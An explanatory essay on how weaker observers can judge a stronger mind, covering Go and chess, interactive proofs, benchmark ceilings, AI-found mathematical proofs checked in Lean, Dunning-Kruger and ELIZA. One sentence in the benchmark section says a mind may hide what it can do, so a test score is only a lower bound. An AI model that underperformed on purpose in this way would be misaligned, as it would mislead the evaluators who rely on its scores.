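If you always lose, you learn very little about how much stronger your opponent is. If you lose all 100 games against a program, you can be fairly confident that it is at least 600 Elo points stronger than you, but the difference could be 700 or 2,000. If a second program also beats you 100 times, you can't tell from those games which of the two is better. You can find out by having them play each other and keeping score.

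Contests don't always rank players consistently. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It beat KataGo in the great majority of games, mostly by getting it to misjudge large circular groups of stones. Yet ordinary amateurs easily beat this program, even though KataGo can beat the best human players. A contest also shows only who is better at that contest, and plenty of strong chess players aren't unusually good at anything else.

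### Testing a much stronger mind

Cole's answer was easy to check because he could write it down in one line. Some true claims don't come with anything so convenient.

In mathematics, a graph is a set of dots with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are the same if you can rename the dots of one so that its lines match those of the other. If a more powerful mind tells you that two large graphs are the same, it can give you the renaming, and you can check it line by line. But if it tells you that they are different, you can't confirm this by trying every renaming, because with 100 dots there are about 10<sup>158</sup> of them.

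Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, published in 1991, found a way for you to check the claim anyway. They call the powerful mind the prover. Rao (2023), in *Lecture 16*, sets out the method in four steps:

1. You secretly pick one of the two graphs at random.
2. You shuffle the names of its dots and send the result to the prover.
3. The prover tells you which graph you started with.
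4. You check whether that is right.

If the graphs are different, the shuffled graph matches only one of them, and a powerful enough prover can always work out which. If they are the same, the shuffled graph could equally have come from either, so the prover can only guess, however intelligent it is. A cheating prover therefore passes one round half the time, two rounds a quarter of the time, and 20 rounds once in 2<sup>20</sup>, or about once in a million.

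Recognising greater intelligence works like a blind tasting. If you can't taste any difference between two wines and your friend says she can, you can pour her 20 glasses in a random order that only you know. If she identifies them all correctly, there is a difference and she can taste it, even though you still can't. You have to avoid giving the order away, because she might read it from your face, as the horse Clever Hans did with his questioners.

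Trevisan (2009) points out in *Notes for Lecture 24* that you ask only questions whose answers you already know. A computer can do your part very quickly, but the only method Trevisan could give the prover takes exponential time, so the work roughly multiplies with each dot you add. In 2015 László Babai found a much faster way to compare graphs, so the prover no longer needs to be so powerful, but a cheating prover's chances of fooling you have not changed.

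In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that a weak but careful questioner can use this kind of conversation to check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take longer than the age of the universe. Two provers who can't talk to each other can convince the questioner of the answers to even more problems, much as detectives learn more by questioning suspects in separate rooms.

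This is a very strong reply to the sceptic, but only for questions with an exact mathematical form. Nobody knows how to put a question like "is this a good plan for the economy?" into that form.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Suppose you believe that the former world champion Garry Kasparov is a better chess player than some ordinary grandmaster, but you are too weak a player to tell how their play differs. In any position, you would predict the same move for both. In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky says that your belief is a prediction about the result. You expect a game between them to end in one of the many positions in which Kasparov has won.

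He compares this to a friend driving you to the airport in a city you don't know. You can't predict each turn, but you can confidently predict that you will get there. You only need to know that your friend wants to take you there, can plan a route and knows the city.

A commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of the essay, objects that the same is true of a coin, which nobody thinks is intelligent. You can't predict any single toss, but you can be almost certain that 1,000 tosses will come out between 45 and 55 percent heads.

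This shows that unpredictable steps with a predictable result aren't enough for intelligence. You can test whether a process is aiming at something by pushing it off course and seeing whether it corrects itself. Your friend finds another way to the airport if a road is closed, but if the first 20 tosses all come up heads, the later tosses only dilute that run and don't make up for it.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names Yudkowsky's point that when you deal with a mind that is better than you at something, you become less sure what it will do and more sure how things will turn out. The name comes from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who tried to write about a superhuman mind and got a rejection letter saying that neither he nor anyone else could write that story. If you could predict every move the chess computer Deep Blue would make, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making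 those moves yourself. Its programmers couldn't predict all its moves, but they knew it would try to win.

Arbital explains this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think each option is. You might give a 50 percent chance to taking your knight, 30 percent to castling, and 20 percent to everything else. RandomBlue then picks its move at random using your percentages. On any single turn, you have the same expectations about both programs' moves, but you expect Deep Blue to beat you and RandomBlue to lose.

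You also react differently when they surprise you. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought very unlikely, you have probably missed something and your position is worse than you thought, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

One exception is noughts and crosses, which you can already play perfectly, so no mind can surprise you with a better move. You also don't always have to know what another mind wants to recognise its intelligence. In an example from Arbital, people find a huge alien machine with superconducting cables. They could tell that its makers were good at moving electricity without knowing what the electricity was for.

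But your reaction to a surprising move depends on what you already believe about the player. If you don't know whether you are facing Deep Blue or RandomBlue, you may not be able to tell from the move alone.

### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Move 37 of the second game was one that hardly any professional would have considered. Google later estimated the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000.

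Michael Redmond, a professional commentating on the game, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, apparently assuming that someone had entered the move wrongly. According to Google Arts & Culture, the move went against all conventional teaching. AlphaGo won the game and took the match 4–1, and the move became famous as a stroke of genius. Lee told Google DeepMind that it had changed his mind about whether AlphaGo was just a machine, and said, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

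Experts first took Move 37 for an error and then, once they knew the result, for something close to a miracle. The second judgment may have been too generous. In *What was so great about Move 37*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, KataGo's main developer writes that today's stronger Go programs rate it as a good move but not the only good one. Their estimate of who is winning hardly changes around that point, and Lee's reply was fine too.

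Two games later, Lee played a move that Google also rated at 1 in 10,000, and AlphaGo began to make strange moves of its own. These were real mistakes, and AlphaGo lost, but spectators who had learned from move 37 might have suspected another brilliant plan. A move far above your level can look the same as one far below it, though in Go you only have to wait an hour or two to find out which it was.

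### When the test runs out

Without an opponent to beat, a very able person needs a hard enough test to show their ability. On a bell curve, about one person in 32,000 has an IQ of 160 or more. Pearson based the WAIS-5 norms on 2,020 people, so the sample probably contained nobody at that level. Any score that high has to be an extrapolation from the results of people who scored lower.

AI models now reach the top of tests written by specialists. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from physicists. One requires the solver to adapt a published black-hole calculation from five dimensions to four and then solve the new equations numerically, which took one of the calculation's original authors about a day. The answer to each problem is a number or series of numbers that nobody could guess.

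OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, at an average cost of less than $3 each. No model solved the remaining problem, which partly depends on an unusual reading of the question. A model far better than Astra at physics could therefore score at most one more point.

The test also can't rank the best models reliably. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 46 problems, and Astra solved all of those plus three more. If the two were equally good and differed on three problems by luck, one of them would solve all three a quarter of the time. Chandra and colleagues ran each model only once in each condition, and when they switched off internet access, both models solved 46. A mind may also hide what it can do, so strictly speaking a test score shows only the least it can do.

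A less obvious problem is that the answer key may be wrong. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they went back to the physicists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions. After the physicists corrected these, all of Astra's disputed answers were right.

Errors in the answer key matter more as the test-taker gets better. If four of the 50 answers in a key are wrong, a physicist who makes no mistakes would score 46, while one who makes only the same four mistakes as the examiners would score 50. The examiners would then rank the worse physicist higher. They can fix this by rechecking every answer that differs from the key, but they may still miss errors that the test-taker shares.

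Still, this gives the sceptic little support. The physicists had got the answers wrong, but they recognised the right ones when Astra's work made them look again.

### Proofs nobody had found

Mathematicians have often had to check answers this year that they couldn't find themselves. Research-level proofs can be very hard to check. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which covers its model's attempts at ten research-level problems, acknowledges that it is difficult to establish whether the attempts are correct without expert review.

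An observer who can't judge a piece of work can ask experts to check it. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when a given number of points are placed on a flat surface. Most mathematicians believed that a square grid was close to the best arrangement. An internal model at OpenAI found arrangements with substantially more such pairs. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it.

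They could tell that the proof was right, but they didn't all take it as a sign of a superior mind. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said that the model hadn't invented anything fundamentally new and had "executed like an amazing mathematician." Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thought that people had probably made less progress because they believed the conjecture. If so, the model may have succeeded partly because it looked where people weren't looking, and a correct answer alone doesn't show how much ability it took to find.

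The other solution is to let a computer check the proof. Mathematicians, or an AI, write out every step in a formal language such as Lean, and a fairly small program checks that each step follows from the ones before. The program needs no insight, so this is an extreme case of a weak mind checking a strong one. Chandra and colleagues cite two examples from 2026:

- OpenAI published a formal proof with its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The proof shows that the equations for moving fluids can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* describes a dispute over where the ideas came from, but that dispute is about credit and doesn't affect whether the proof is correct.
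- An AI-found proof in Lean settled a well-known question about percolation. Imagine an infinite grid in which each link is open with a certain probability. Above a critical probability, an infinite network of open links appears. The proof shows that there is no such network at exactly the critical probability.

People still have to read the theorem a computer has proved, because a proof checker confirms that the theorem follows but not that it is the one they wanted. The Navier–Stokes proof, for instance, allows a smooth outside force to push the fluid, according to Live Science. But a theorem's statement is usually far shorter and easier to understand than its proof.

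### When there is no final score

Most important decisions can't be checked like a proof or scored like a game. Suppose one adviser's decisions turn out well 60 percent of the time and another's 50 percent. That difference is valuable, but after ten decisions each, the better adviser will be ahead only about 59 percent of the time and behind about 25 percent. If they each make one big decision a year, you could easily spend a decade listening to the worse one. People may also disagree about whether a decision turned out well.

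The same difficulty arises in science. Chandra and colleagues think that current AI models are much better at solving physics problems than at choosing interesting ones, and say that the models spend too much effort on details that a human would find dull. They admit they can't quantify this impression, though it is probably right about today's models. But a physicist might have the same impression of an AI whose taste was much better than their own, as Redmond did when he moved the stone, and it could take decades to find out which details mattered.

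### How well people judge ability

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning described four studies in which Cornell students took tests of humour, logic or grammar and estimated how they compared with other students. Those in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but put themselves at the 62nd. The best students underestimated themselves. Kruger and Dunning concluded that people who lack a skill often can't tell, because they would need the same skill to notice.

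This finding resembles the sceptical argument and has become very popular, but much of the pattern may be statistical. Students in the bottom quarter are, by definition, at about the 12th percentile on average. If every student guessed the 65th percentile, the bottom quarter would overestimate themselves by about 53 points, and the top quarter, at about the 87th percentile, would underestimate themselves by about 22. The graph would look much the same even if weak students were no worse than strong ones at judging themselves. In 2020 Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski tested 929 people using methods that avoid this problem, and found little sign that low scorers were especially bad at judging themselves.

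In their grammar study, Kruger and Dunning also tested how well people judge others' ability, by asking the best and worst students to mark five other students' tests. The best students' marks correlated with the true scores at about 0.66, and the worst students' marks at about 0.37. After seeing the other tests, the best students raised their estimates of themselves, but the worst students didn't lower theirs, although most of those tests were better than their own.

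The criticism about percentiles doesn't apply to the marking, because the markers weren't estimating their own ability. There were fewer than 40 markers, so the exact figures are uncertain, but it would be surprising if people who didn't know the rules of grammar marked as well as those who did. Still, 0.37 is well above zero, so the weak students were poor judges but had some ability to tell good answers from bad, even without an answer key. With a key, they could have marked the tests almost perfectly.

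### Fluent language

When people have no answer key, they tend to judge intelligence by how someone talks. This works fairly well for humans, since vocabulary is one of the better single measures of *g*, but badly for machines.

ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, looked for key words and rephrased the user's sentences, yet some judges in a recent Turing test took it for a person. If you typed "My boyfriend made me come here", it might reply "Your boyfriend made you come here", and if you mentioned your mother, it might ask about your family. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT, was alarmed by how seriously people took it. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

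The linguist Emily Bender argues that people make the same mistake with language models. When we hear or read language, we automatically imagine someone who means something by it, so a text can seem thoughtful even if no thought went into it. In 2020 Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this with a story about two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. It manages small talk, but when a bear attacks and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

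Bender is right that fluency is weak evidence of intelligence, and ELIZA shows how little it takes to impress people. But this argument concerns what observers can infer from fluent text, and it doesn't show that a fluent system lacks other abilities. The octopus story also suggests a better test, which is to give the system a new problem whose solution has to work. ELIZA would fail any such test. Astra solved 49 new physics problems on which a reply that only sounded like physics would have scored nothing. Bender could still say that Astra doesn't know what an electron is, any more than the octopus knows what a bear is. That raises a serious question about understanding, but observers don't have to answer it to recognise that Astra can do calculations most physicists can't.
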